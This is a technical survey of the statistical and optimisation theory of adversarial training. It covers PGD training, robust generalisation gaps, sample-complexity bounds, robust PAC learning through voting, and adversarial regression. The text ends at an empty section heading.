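# Statistical and Optimisation Theory of Adversarial Training

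## Adversarial training and the gap to be explained

Adversarial training fits a classifier so that small, deliberate changes to its inputs do not change its answers. The need for it arose in image recognition. An ordinary neural network can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy that looks the same to a person but has each pixel shifted slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error. Researchers call such a copy an adversarial example. Adversarial training searches for the worst small change to each training input and fits the model to the changed input.

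Adversarial training protects networks against attacks, but it has two recurring shortcomings. The network learns to withstand attacks on nearly all of its training images, yet the same attacks succeed far more often on new images. It also usually misclassifies more unaltered images than an ordinarily trained network does. Statisticians, optimisation theorists and deep learning researchers have each developed explanations for these shortcomings, using a small set of shared definitions.

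### Perturbation sets and two kinds of error

Let x be an input, a vector of d numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and let y be its true label. The perturbation set B(x) contains every input that the attacker may put in place of x. The usual choice is a ball:

B(x) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }

The perturbation radius ε caps the size of the change, and the norm ‖·‖ determines how size is measured. The maximum norm, ℓ∞, takes the largest change to any single coordinate, so an attacker with ε = 8 on the usual 0–255 pixel scale may change every pixel value by up to 8. The Euclidean norm, ℓ2, measures ordinary distance, and ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes. For images, the survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also requires the altered picture to stay within the valid pixel range. The ball of allowed changes is only a crude approximation of the changes that leave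 an image looking the same to a person, and it is used largely because it is easy to write down.

A classifier f then has two error rates on data drawn from the population:

standard error = P[ f(x) ≠ y ]

robust error = P[ f(x′) ≠ y for at least one x′ in B(x) ]

The robust error is always at least as large as the standard error, since x itself belongs to B(x). Experimenters mostly report accuracy, which is one minus the error.

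### The min-max objective and the training loop

Ordinary training lowers the average loss over the n training examples, where the loss L(θ, x, y) is a smooth penalty for wrong or hesitant answers and θ stands for the model's weights. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss within each perturbation set:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ max { L(θ, x′, yᵢ) : x′ in B(xᵢ) }

This average is the robust loss. The attacker solves the maximisation inside the sum with the model held fixed, and the trainer solves the minimisation outside it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made this formulation standard in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), and they trace it back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work of the 1930s and 1940s. The formulation is appealing because a small enough worst-case loss at an input guarantees that no allowed change to that input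 can cause a mistake, whatever method the attacker uses.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One step of adversarial training in the maximum norm, with K inner steps of size s and learning rate r, runs as follows.

1. Take a small batch of m training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ).
2. For each one, pick a random starting point x′ᵢ in B(xᵢ).
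3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x′ᵢ, keeping the weights θ fixed. Replace x′ᵢ by x′ᵢ + s · sign(gradient).
4. Clip every coordinate of x′ᵢ back to within ε of the same coordinate of xᵢ, and to the valid pixel range.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until K steps are complete.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the final points x′ᵢ, and average it over the batch.
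7. Subtract r times this average from θ, and start again with a new batch.

Step 3 uses only the sign of the input gradient because, under a maximum-norm limit, the attacker gains most by moving every coordinate as far as it allows. On CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and seven steps of size 2. On MNIST (handwritten digits), they used ε = 0.3 on a 0–1 pixel scale and 40 steps of size 0.01. The seven steps on CIFAR-10 add seven gradient computations to each weight update, so this takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

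An earlier version, which needed less computation, took a single step of size ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to cut a network's error on single-step adversarial MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its error on clean digits also fell slightly. Mądry and colleagues found that, at large ε, networks trained on single-step examples learned to handle those examples but showed no robustness to PGD, a stronger attack.

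The same weakness affects measurement. Another attack may succeed where the tested one fails, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty. Current practice is stricter. For example, *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports results for AutoAttack, a set of four attacks.

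### The linear case, where the inner problem has an exact answer

For a linear classifier the inner maximisation needs no search. Let the classifier answer with the sign of w·x + b, and let the label y be +1 or −1. The margin y(w·x + b) is positive exactly when the answer is right. An attacker who adds δ to the input changes the margin by y(w·δ), and wants that change to be as negative as possible. Since the ball of allowed δ is symmetric about zero, the label makes no difference to how far the attacker can push:

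min { y(w·δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε } = −ε · max { w·u : ‖u‖ ≤ 1 } = −ε‖w‖\*

The last maximum is the definition of the dual norm ‖w‖\*. Hence

worst-case margin = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖\*

The maximum norm and ℓ1 are duals of each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual. In the maximum-norm case, the best u has entries sign(wⱼ), so w·u is the sum of the absolute weights.

A linear classifier with w = (1, 1) and b = 0 gives the input x = (0.5, 0.2), with label +1, a clean margin of 0.7. The ℓ1 norm of w is 2, so an attacker with radius ε = 0.1 in the maximum norm can reduce the margin by 0.2, to a worst-case value of 0.5, by moving x to (0.4, 0.1). Reducing the margin to zero takes a radius of 0.7/2 = 0.35. With w = (1, 0), which ignores the weaker second coordinate, the clean margin falls to 0.5, but the input withstands any radius below 0.5. A classifier can thus gain robustness by ignoring a feature that carries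 some information, which is the origin of the debate over whether robustness must reduce accuracy.

The identity also explains why tiny changes do so much damage in high dimension. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If the entries of w all have the same magnitude and w has Euclidean length 1, its ℓ1 norm is √3072, about 55, so an attacker who changes each pixel value by 8/255 can reduce the margin by about 1.7. Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect on a logistic regression that classified handwritten 3s and 7s, whose error rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

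Adversarial training of that model amounts to minimising the average of

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

This resembles ordinary ℓ1 regularisation, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss, but here the norm is inside the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the penalty can therefore fade once the model classifies an example with a large margin, whereas an ordinary penalty never does. A network with hidden layers has no such formula, because its gradient changes as the input moves. PGD takes repeated steps to try to follow that change.

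### The gap

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 that fitted the training set almost completely, even under attack. Its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%, about 50 points lower. Clean test accuracy was near 87%, so the network generalised poorly mostly under attack. (The paper labels the 87% "test error", which is a slip, since Mądry and colleagues report 87.3% clean accuracy for their own CIFAR-10 network.) Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, reported robust training accuracy of about 96% for the same method, against the same 47% on test images.

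That is an error of about 4% on the training set and 53% on the test set, a robust generalisation gap of about 49 points. Well-tuned convolutional networks rarely have a gap this large in ordinary training. On MNIST, by contrast, Schmidt and colleagues reached about 90% robust test accuracy, with training and test error close together. Any explanation of the CIFAR-10 result must therefore be consistent with the same method generalising well on MNIST, against a nominally much larger ε.

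Adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy by about eight points for the wide network that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, which reached 95.2% with ordinary training.

These figures are all historical, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has since risen considerably. The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk but not disappeared. In *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, the ten most robust models trail the median ordinary model by 4.6 to 15.1 points of clean accuracy, depending on the benchmark track.

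### Four parts of the robust error

A robust test error of 53% is a sum, and the three lines of theory mostly work on different terms of it. In 2007 Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the excess error of an ordinary learner into three parts. Their split carries over to robust error once the best attainable error is added as a fourth. Write R(f) for the robust error of f on the population, and R\* for the lowest robust error that any classifier could reach. Let g be the best classifier in the model class, for instance all networks of a given architecture. Let h be the robust empirical risk minimiser (RERM), the member of the class with the fewest robust errors on the sample, and let f be the model that training actually returns. Then

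R(f) = R\* + [R(g) − R\*] + [R(h) − R(g)] + [R(f) − R(h)]

The first term, R\*, need not be zero. If two inputs with different labels lie within 2ε of each other, some point belongs to both perturbation sets, and any label a classifier assigns to that point is wrong for one of the inputs. The second term is the error due to the model class, which is zero only if the class contains a classifier as good as the best possible. The third comes from the finite sample, since h performs best on n examples but may not be best on the population. The last comes from imperfect training, which includes an inner search that misses the worst perturbation, a smooth loss that replaces the count of errors, and an optimiser that stops early or reaches one solution among many.

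Few robust errors on the training set do not show that this last term is small. The 2018 network made few such errors, but a large network can fit the same sample in many ways, and those fits can differ widely on new data. The term can even be negative, because a half-trained model sometimes does better on test images than a fully trained one, a phenomenon known as robust overfitting. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) defines optimisation error differently, as the gap between the trained model's robust loss and the lowest possible robust loss, both measured on the training set. Under that definition, a network that fits its sample perfectly has no optimisation error, and the whole difference between its training and test loss counts as generalisation error.

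Statistical theory deals mainly with the best attainable error and the error due to a finite sample. It assumes ideal training, in which the learner returns the RERM, or an exact minimiser of the robust loss, however long that takes. Its lower bounds on the number of examples, however, apply to every learning algorithm. Much of this work also sets the second term, the error due to the choice of class, to zero by assuming that the class contains the right answer. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models*, criticised earlier generalisation bounds for this assumption and proved one that includes the second term. For inputs the size of images, their bound on the excess robust loss shrinks very slowly as the sample grows, so it is better evidence about which quantities matter than about how any particular network will perform.

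Optimisation theory covers the error due to imperfect training. With the sample and architecture fixed, it concerns whether gradient steps on PGD examples reduce the robust loss, and which of the many solutions they reach. The first question can be answered without test data, but the choice of solution matters because it affects performance on new images.

Deep-learning theorists start with the model-class term and ask how large a network must be before it can be robust at all. They then follow a particular kind of network through training to see which features it learns and which examples it memorises, so their work also bears on the third and fourth terms. They usually hold the data fixed, using a simplified distribution designed so that useful features and noise are easy to tell apart.

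A few results cross these boundaries. *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (2023) jointly bounds the data and training needed, and proves that adversarial training can come arbitrarily close to the optimal robust value of a convex surrogate loss. The proof uses a linear approximation of the network and assumes that the network's width and the number of examples can be set as the bound requires. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the theorem does not quantify how much of the 53% they account for.

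## Statistical view: how many samples robust learning needs

Schmidt and colleagues showed that robust learning can have a far higher sample complexity than standard learning, meaning that a learner needs far more examples to reach a given error. Most early work on defences had assumed that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, which are enough for a network to label clean images well, were also enough to make it robust. On Schmidt and colleagues' view, an adversarially trained network fails on attacked test images because the training set holds too little information about how to resist attacks, and a better optimiser or architecture cannot make up for this. They claimed only that this explains the difficulty "at least partially".

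### The Gaussian model

Their main theorem concerns a deliberately simple kind of data. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yθ + σg

Here θ is an unknown vector of d numbers with Euclidean length √d, so a typical entry has size 1. The vector g is independent standard Gaussian noise, and σ sets the noise level. The two classes form round clouds of points centred at θ and −θ. A simple learner multiplies each training input by its label, averages the results into a vector w, and classifies a new input x by the sign of w·x.

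When σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4), a single training example gives this learner a standard error of at most 1%, with high probability. No one coordinate reveals much, because the noise swamps the signal, but the evidence from d coordinates adds up. An attacker in the maximum norm can push every coordinate slightly against that evidence, and those pushes add up too. For ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, the learner's robust error falls to 1% or less once

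n ≥ C ε²√d

for some constant C. At smaller radii one example is still enough. In the other direction, Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning algorithm, linear or not, has an expected robust error of almost one half when

n ≤ c ε²√d / log d

for another constant c. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input has a robust error of one half, so below this sample size there is nothing useful to learn. The two bounds differ only by constants and the factor log d.

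Suppose d = 10,000, so that √d is 100 and d^(1/4) is 10. Let every entry of θ be +1 or −1 and let σ = 6.5. With one training example, and w scaled to length 1, the average clean margin w·θ is about 15.2. The noise in the margin has a standard deviation of 6.5, so the margin is positive about 99% of the time. But the ℓ1 norm of w is about 80, so by the dual-norm formula an attacker with ε = 0.25 subtracts 20 from every margin. The average margin drops to −4.8 and the robust error is about 77%. Averaging six examples reduces the noise in w and raises w·θ to about 35, while the ℓ1 norm stays near 80. The attacker still subtracts 20, which leaves an average margin of about 15 and a robust error of about 1%. The formula ε²√d gives 6.25 examples for these values.

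The number of examples needed for robust learning grows with dimension. If d rises to a million and σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4), one example still gives about 1% standard error, but 1% robust error takes 28 examples.

The constants in the published bounds are much looser than this calculation. The paper's explicit guarantee requires 64ε²√d examples, or 400 in the case above, and covers only noise levels up to about 0.31. The lower bound is also loose: at d = 10,000 and ε = 0.25 it does not rule out learning from one example, and at this relative noise level it does so only once d is around a million. The theorem is best read as describing how the number of examples needed grows with dimension, and it gives no usable count for an image of 3,072 numbers.

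### Why no algorithm escapes

The proof of the lower bound treats θ itself as random, with independent standard Gaussian entries. After seeing n examples, a statistician who reasons perfectly still has only a blurred idea of θ: a Gaussian distribution centred at

μ = n/(σ² + n) × (the average of yᵢxᵢ)

Given the sample, a new input with label +1 follows a Gaussian distribution centred at μ, and one with label −1 follows a Gaussian with the same spread centred at −μ. The attacker subtracts μ from every positive input and adds μ to every negative one. Both classes then have the same Gaussian distribution centred at zero, so the input gives no information about its label, and any classifier is wrong half the time on average.

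The attacker is allowed to make this move whenever no entry of μ exceeds ε. Each entry of μ is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of the d entries is about √(2 log d) standard deviations. The move is therefore allowed while n is below roughly ε²σ²/(2 log d), which is of order ε²√d/log d because σ² is of order √d.

The attacker needs no knowledge of the classifier, because one shift per class defeats every architecture and training method. This matches the common observation that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

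The random θ is the model's weak point as an account of real images, because the bound holds on average over all directions in which the classes might differ. A learner with good prior knowledge of the direction could need fewer examples, and so could any learner if real images have less noise than the model assumes. Schmidt and colleagues pointed out both possibilities and noted that convolutional layers already build in some knowledge of this kind. Their theorem proves that a shortage of data can by itself produce a gap like CIFAR-10's, but experiments that add data are needed to test whether it does so on CIFAR-10.

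### Thresholding and the case of MNIST

Classifiers for MNIST digits generalise well under attack, and a second model from Schmidt and colleagues may explain why. MNIST pixels are almost all black or white, so in this Bernoulli model every coordinate of x is +1 or −1. For label y, each coordinate of x matches the corresponding coordinate of yθ, a corner of the d-dimensional cube, with probability 1/2 + τ. When τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), one training example is again enough for a standard error of at most 1%.

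Robust accuracy is harder to achieve than standard accuracy for linear classifiers here too. Even the ideal classifier, w = θ, has an average margin of 2τd and an ℓ1 norm of d, so an attacker with ε = 2τ can reduce this average margin to zero. For example, when d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, this happens at ε = 0.2. For smaller ε, any method that returns a linear classifier needs on the order of ε²d/log d examples, or about √d, up to the logarithm, when ε is comparable to τ.

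A non-linear step that replaces each coordinate of the attacked input with its sign removes the need for extra samples. Each original coordinate was +1 or −1, so an attacker with ε below 1 cannot change any sign, and the step restores the original input exactly. With this step added in front, the classifier learned from one example has a robust error of at most 1% for every ε below 1.

Schmidt and colleagues found that thresholding also helps on real digits. With a fixed thresholding layer in front, an MNIST network needed far fewer examples to become robust. Even without adversarial training, it came close to the best robustness then published at ε = 0.1. The layer made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values. Two datasets that are equally easy to classify can therefore need very different amounts of data for robustness, and the nominal radius is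 a poor guide to which needs more.

### Guarantees that hold for every distribution

The Gaussian and Bernoulli models assume a particular form for the data distribution and allow any classifier. Learning theory usually fixes a class of classifiers instead, such as all linear ones, and looks for a sample size that works for every distribution. In the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, the learner must return a classifier with error at most α, except with probability at most p. The simplest case is the realisable one, in which some member of the class makes no errors.

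The number of examples that ordinary PAC learning needs depends on the VC dimension V of the class, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. On the order of (V + log(1/p))/α examples are enough, and some distributions require that many. A learner that picks the member of the class with the fewest training errors needs at most a logarithmic factor more.

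Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that there is a class of VC dimension one on which no proper learner reaches low robust error, however many examples it is given. A proper learner must return a member of the class. The RERM is a proper learner, so it fails on this class too.

The construction starts with 3n points whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Every classifier in the class labels all 3n points +1, but outputs −1 at n weak spots, one in each of n perturbation sets. No two classifiers share a weak spot, and for any n of the points, some classifier has its weak spots near exactly those points. The VC dimension is one because no pair of inputs can receive all four labellings. Two weak spots of the same classifier always get equal labels, and weak spots of different classifiers never both get −1.

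Now let the true label always be +1 and the data come from only 2n of the points. One classifier has all its weak spots near the other n points, so its robust error is zero. A learner with n examples can avoid weak spots near the points in its sample, but the sample doesn't reveal which of the remaining points belong to the distribution. On average, at least half of its chosen classifier's weak spots lie near points that do, so the expected robust error is at least 1/4. Joining such classes together for every n gives one class on which proper learners fail at every sample size.

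No two classifiers share a weak spot, so taking the majority vote of any three avoids the problem, because the vote is +1 everywhere. The vote is not in the class, so a learner that returns it is improper.

Montasser and colleagues then proved that an improper learner of this general kind succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension V and every perturbation set. Their learner combined many RERMs by boosting, a method that trains classifiers in sequence, each concentrating on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. The number of samples it needed grew with V × V\*, where V\* is the dual VC dimension, the VC dimension after swapping the roles of inputs and classifiers. V\* can be as large as 2^(V+1) − 1, which is 2,047 when V is 10, so robust learning seemed to need perhaps thousands of times as many samples as ordinary learning.

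Three years later, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, defined a different dimension, which depends on the perturbation set as well as the class and is finite exactly when robust learning is possible. VC dimension alone does not determine this, because some classes of infinite VC dimension can be learned robustly. For example, if the attacker may replace any input with any other, only the two constant classifiers are worth considering, and one example is enough to choose between them. They also showed that, for some classes of infinite VC dimension, a learner that sees perturbations only of its training points, as adversarial training does, can fail even though a learner that knows the whole perturbation map needs no examples. They conjectured that their new dimension never exceeds the order of the VC dimension, which would mean that robustness does not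 increase the number of examples needed in the worst case.

### Voting over random subsamples

Two papers settled this question in 2026. In August, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) proved that on the order of (V + log(1/p))/α examples are enough in the realisable case, the same as for ordinary learning. Its learner trains RERMs on random resamples of the data and lets them vote, an old technique called bagging. In September, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently reached the same result with a different resampling scheme and a short proof. It also proved that on the order of (V + log(1/p))/α² examples are enough when no member of the class is perfect and the learner has to come within α of the best member's robust error. Montasser's bound for that case has extra logarithmic factors.

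These rates cannot be improved beyond constant factors. When the perturbation set contains only x itself, robust learning is ordinary learning, which has matching lower bounds.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's method, binomial bagging, takes two steps in the realisable case.

1. For every subset A of the n training examples, run the RERM on A and keep the resulting classifier h_A.
2. To label an input, take the majority vote of all 2ⁿ classifiers.

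The proof estimates the error by leaving out one example at a time. For each example i, it runs the method on the other n − 1 and checks whether the vote is wrong anywhere in B(xᵢ). Let k be the number of examples for which it is, and for each of these let zᵢ be a point in B(xᵢ) where the vote is wrong. The claim is that k is at most 60V for every n.

The first half of the argument shows that many subsets produce bad classifiers. Half of all subsets omit example i. The vote of their classifiers is wrong at zᵢ, so at least half of those classifiers are wrong there. At least a quarter of all 2ⁿ classifiers therefore err at zᵢ. The same holds for each of the k points, so the average classifier errs on at least k/4 of them. It follows that at least one sixteenth of the classifiers err on k/5 or more.

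The second half shows that there cannot be so many. A class of VC dimension V can produce only a limited number of error patterns on k points, at most (ek/V)^V once k exceeds V, where e ≈ 2.718. Some single pattern with at least k/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2ⁿ/(16(ek/V)^V) subsets. But a classifier trained on example i is correct on the whole of B(xᵢ), including zᵢ, so every subset that yields this pattern must omit the same k/5 or more examples. At most 2^(n − k/5) subsets do that. Putting the two counts together gives

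2^(k/5) ≤ 16 (ek/V)^V

The left side grows exponentially in k, while the right side grows only as a power of k. With V = 1 and k = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, so the inequality fails. For every V, it fails whenever k is at least 60V.

Holding out one of n + 1 examples and testing on it is equivalent to training on n examples and testing on a fresh one, so the vote's expected robust error is at most 60V/(n + 1). Hanneke and Shaeiri then strengthen this bound on the average error into one that holds with high probability, by taking a further vote over classifiers built from longer and longer initial segments of the sample.

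The argument doesn't depend on the size or shape of the perturbation set, because the proof needs only one bad point per example and a retained example protects every point in its perturbation set. Montasser's analysis gives another view of the same effect. At any fixed point near a typical input, few of the RERMs are wrong, but each RERM may be wrong at some point of its own. An attacker can exploit a single classifier's errors, but a vote fails only at points where many classifiers are wrong.

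Running 2ⁿ RERMs for the vote is infeasible, but Montasser proved that a random selection on the order of V\* + log(1/p) is enough. He also proved that the dependence on V\* is unavoidable for some classes, whereas in ordinary learning a vote of three classifiers is enough. For every V there are classes with V\* = 2^(V+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes fewer than V\* calls to the RERM has a robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it has. With fewer calls, there are always two nearly interchangeable inputs with opposite labels to which each returned classifier gives the same answer, so no combination of the classifiers can separate them.

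The exponential growth is thus now in computation instead of the number of samples, and it affects only some classes. For linear classifiers V\* equals V, and for networks with threshold activations it is at most polynomial in V.

These theorems do not closely match modern practice. Each RERM call stands for a full adversarial training run that finds the best network exactly, which can be computationally intractable and which real training does not do. The theorems also give no useful guarantee for very large networks. A network that can fit any labelling of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, so the bound requires more images than the dataset has. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting over networks adversarially trained on random subsamples would narrow the robust generalisation gap in practice.

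### Why the two results agree

Hanneke and Shaeiri concluded that robust learning needs no more samples than standard learning when the guarantee must hold for every distribution. Schmidt and colleagues had earlier proved that it needs about √d times as many samples on a particular family of distributions. The results are consistent because they compare robust learning with different baselines.

Schmidt and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether, in d dimensions, on the order of d examples would also be enough against an attacker at test time. The same year, *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (2018) showed that they are enough for linear classifiers. The VC dimension of these classifiers' robust errors is at most d + 1, which is the VC dimension of their ordinary errors. RERM therefore succeeds with the usual number of examples, and no voting is necessary.

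With d = 10,000 and a target error of 1%, the worst-case bound d/α allows up to a million examples, if the constant is 1. The Gaussian model at ε = 0.25 needed only about six, even with the attacker present. Without the attacker, one example was enough for clean accuracy. The worst-case theorem allows any increase over that baseline that keeps the total below the order of d/α.

Image recognition resembles the Gaussian model in this respect, since networks reach high clean accuracy with far fewer images than worst-case theory requires. The 2026 theorems therefore do not show that CIFAR-10's gap is avoidable, but they add a second statistical explanation for it. A sample may contain enough information to learn a robust classifier even though the RERM, which must choose a single member of its class, fails to learn one.

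### A floor that data cannot lower

In classification, the best attainable robust error is zero whenever the classes lie far enough apart. In regression, the prediction of a number, it stays above zero if the true function varies. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (Peng and Yang, 2025) determines the resulting limit up to constant factors. The learner sees n noisy values of an unknown function f on the d-dimensional unit cube. An attacker then moves a new input x to some x′ within Euclidean distance ε, and the loss is the absolute difference between the prediction at x′ and the true value f(x), raised to a power q.

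The only assumption about f is its smoothness β. For β up to 1, this means that f changes by at most a constant times s^β over a distance s, and larger values of β put similar limits on its derivatives. The minimax rate, the best worst-case expected loss that any method can guarantee, is then of order

ε^(q·min(1, β)) + n^(−qβ/(2β + d))

The second term is the classical rate for learning a smooth function without an attacker. The first comes from the attack, and more data does not reduce it. Even a learner that knows f perfectly must predict at x′ without knowing which x it came from, and f may differ between the possible origins by as much as ε^min(1, β).

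Peng and Yang's estimator reaches the rate by dividing the cube into cells and fitting one polynomial per cell to the data nearby. When the attack is weak, the usual cell width is best. Once ε exceeds that width, the cells should be about ε wide, so that each fit averages over a region as wide as the attack.

Peng and Yang also warn that a low ordinary error does not guarantee a low adversarial error. An estimator can be badly wrong at isolated points spaced so finely that the attacker can reach one from every input. These points have zero total volume, so they do not affect the ordinary squared error, but they make the adversarial error large. This is the regression counterpart of the hidden weak spots in the class of VC dimension one. The rate is a benchmark for all methods, but Peng and Yang did not analyse whether adversarial training attains it.

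A small case shows how the two terms trade off. Set every constant to 1 and take smoothness β = 1, dimension d = 2, squared error (q = 2) and ε = 0.1. The bound becomes

0.01 + 1/√n

With 100 examples, the total is 0.11, almost all of it due to too little data. With 10,000 examples, the two terms are equal and the total is 0.02. A million examples reduce it only to 0.011, and no amount of data takes it below 0.01.

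The crossover point, ε^(−(2 + d)), depends heavily on the input dimension d. At ε = 0.1 it is 10⁴ for d = 2 but 10^3074 for an input with as many numbers as a CIFAR-10 image. If smoothness were the only structure available, no image classifier could get enough data, with or without an attacker. Networks that learn from 50,000 photographs must therefore exploit far more structure than this theory assumes.

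## Statistical view: exact error formulas for linear models

For linear models, theorists can compute the robust error that a particular sample produces, which sample-size theorems do not give. They let the number of examples n and the number of features d grow together with the ratio n/d fixed, a setting called proportional asymptotics. Random fluctuations then average out, and the standard and robust errors of the trained model converge to definite numbers, which a computer can find by solving a few equations.

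The ratio n/d is held fixed so that the finite sample adds a noticeable error without preventing the model from learning. Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training*, analysed the extremes on either side for linear regression trained by gradient descent on attacked examples. When n was far larger than d², the model reached the lowest possible robust loss. When d was far larger than n, the robust training loss fell almost to zero, but the robust test loss was no better than that of a model that always predicts zero.

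### The adversarial squared loss

The simplest exact formulas concern regression, where the model predicts a number y by w·x and pays the square of the residual r = y − w·x. An attacker who adds δ to the input changes the residual to r − w·δ. By the dual-norm formula, w·δ can take any value between −ε‖w‖\* and ε‖w‖\*. The attacker does the most damage by pushing the residual further from zero, whichever side it is on, so

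max { (r − w·δ)² : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε } = (|r| + ε‖w‖\*)²

Averaging over the training examples and multiplying out the square gives the robust loss:

(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ² + 2ε‖w‖\* · (1/n) Σᵢ |rᵢ| + ε²‖w‖\*²

Ordinary least squares minimises only the average of rᵢ². The two added terms penalise large coefficients, so adversarial training acts as regularisation. The term ε²‖w‖\*² is a fixed penalty, like the multiple of the squared Euclidean norm that ridge regression adds to the squared loss. The middle term adapts to the data. Its strength is proportional to the average absolute residual, so coefficients of the same size are penalised more when the model fits badly.

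The attacker's norm determines the penalty on the coefficients. Training against an ℓ2 attacker penalises their Euclidean norm, as ridge regression does. Training against a maximum-norm attacker penalises the sum of their absolute values, as does the lasso, which is known for setting many coefficients to exactly zero.

### Interpolation, the lasso and ridge regression

When d exceeds n, infinitely many coefficient vectors usually fit the training data exactly. The one with the smallest dual norm is the minimum-norm interpolator. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, proved that it minimises the robust loss if and only if ε is no larger than

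1 / (n · maxᵢ |aᵢ|)

Here X is the matrix whose rows are the inputs, and a is the vector that maximises a·y subject to ‖Xᵀa‖ ≤ 1. They also proved that the zero model, w = 0, minimises the robust loss if and only if ε is at least ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁.

A small example has two training points, (1, 0, 0) with target 2 and (0, 1, 0) with target 1, and an ℓ2 attacker. The minimum-norm interpolator is w = (2, 1, 0). The vector a is (2, 1)/√5, whose largest entry is about 0.894, so adversarial training returns w at every radius up to the threshold 1/(2 × 0.894), or about 0.56. Above a radius of √5/3, or about 0.75, it returns the zero model. For any finite λ > 0, ridge regression with penalty λ returns (2, 1, 0)/(1 + 2λ), which is nonzero but does not fit the data exactly.

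At small radii, adversarial training adds no robustness beyond that of the minimum-norm interpolator. It reaches an interpolator exactly once the radius falls below a threshold, whereas ridge regression and the lasso only approach one as their penalty vanishes. In Ribeiro and colleagues' simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, the training error dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted threshold.

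Between the two extremes, the solution often follows the path of the lasso or of ridge regression. Suppose that every target is positive, that every feature averages zero over the sample, and that the coefficients are small enough that no prediction exceeds its target. The predictions then average zero, so the average absolute residual equals the average target ȳ, and the robust loss becomes

(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ² + (ε‖w‖\* + ȳ)² − ȳ²

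The penalty now depends on w only through its dual norm, and it increases with that norm. For some penalty strength, the minimiser therefore also solves a lasso problem if the attacker uses the maximum norm, or a ridge problem if the attacker uses ℓ2. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the equivalence holds approximately under the looser condition that the features are symmetrically distributed about zero. On records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, maximum-norm adversarial training and the lasso gave nearly identical coefficients over the whole range of radii and penalties.

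### Choosing the radius

When adversarial training is used only for prediction, with no attacker in mind, the radius is a tuning parameter. The lasso's theoretical guarantee requires a penalty proportional to the noise level, which is usually unknown. Maximum-norm adversarial training avoids this problem. Ribeiro and colleagues' error bound holds once the radius ε exceeds 3‖Xᵀe‖∞/‖e‖₁, where e is the vector of noise in the targets. Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the required radius stays the same. A radius of order √(log d / n), multiplied by the largest feature value, achieves the same rate as a lasso tuned with a known noise level. On genetic data from wheat, adversarial training with a radius set using simulated noise predicted about as well as a lasso tuned by cross-validation.

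The square-root lasso, which penalises the square root of the mean squared residual, already had this property. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, showed that the two methods are ends of one family. In this family the attacker chooses a separate radius tᵢ for each example, subject to

((1/n) Σᵢ tᵢᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ ε

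As p goes to infinity, the method becomes ordinary adversarial training, in which every example gets radius ε. At p = 2, the attacker has a budget shared across examples and perturbs those with large residuals more, and the worst-case loss is the square of the square-root lasso's objective. For every p ≥ 2, the user can choose the radius without knowing the noise level.

These recommended radii shrink as the sample grows. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (2024) analyses an adaptive version of the method with a radius that shrinks faster than 1/√n but slower than 1/n. If only s of the d true coefficients are non-zero, the variance of the estimator's limiting distribution is proportional to s, so the estimator improves on least squares whenever some coefficients are zero. A real attacker's radius does not shrink when the defender collects more data,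 so these results do not show which radius to use for defence. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, the training radius that gave the lowest error under attack sometimes differed from the attacker's radius.

### Trade-off curves for Gaussian regression

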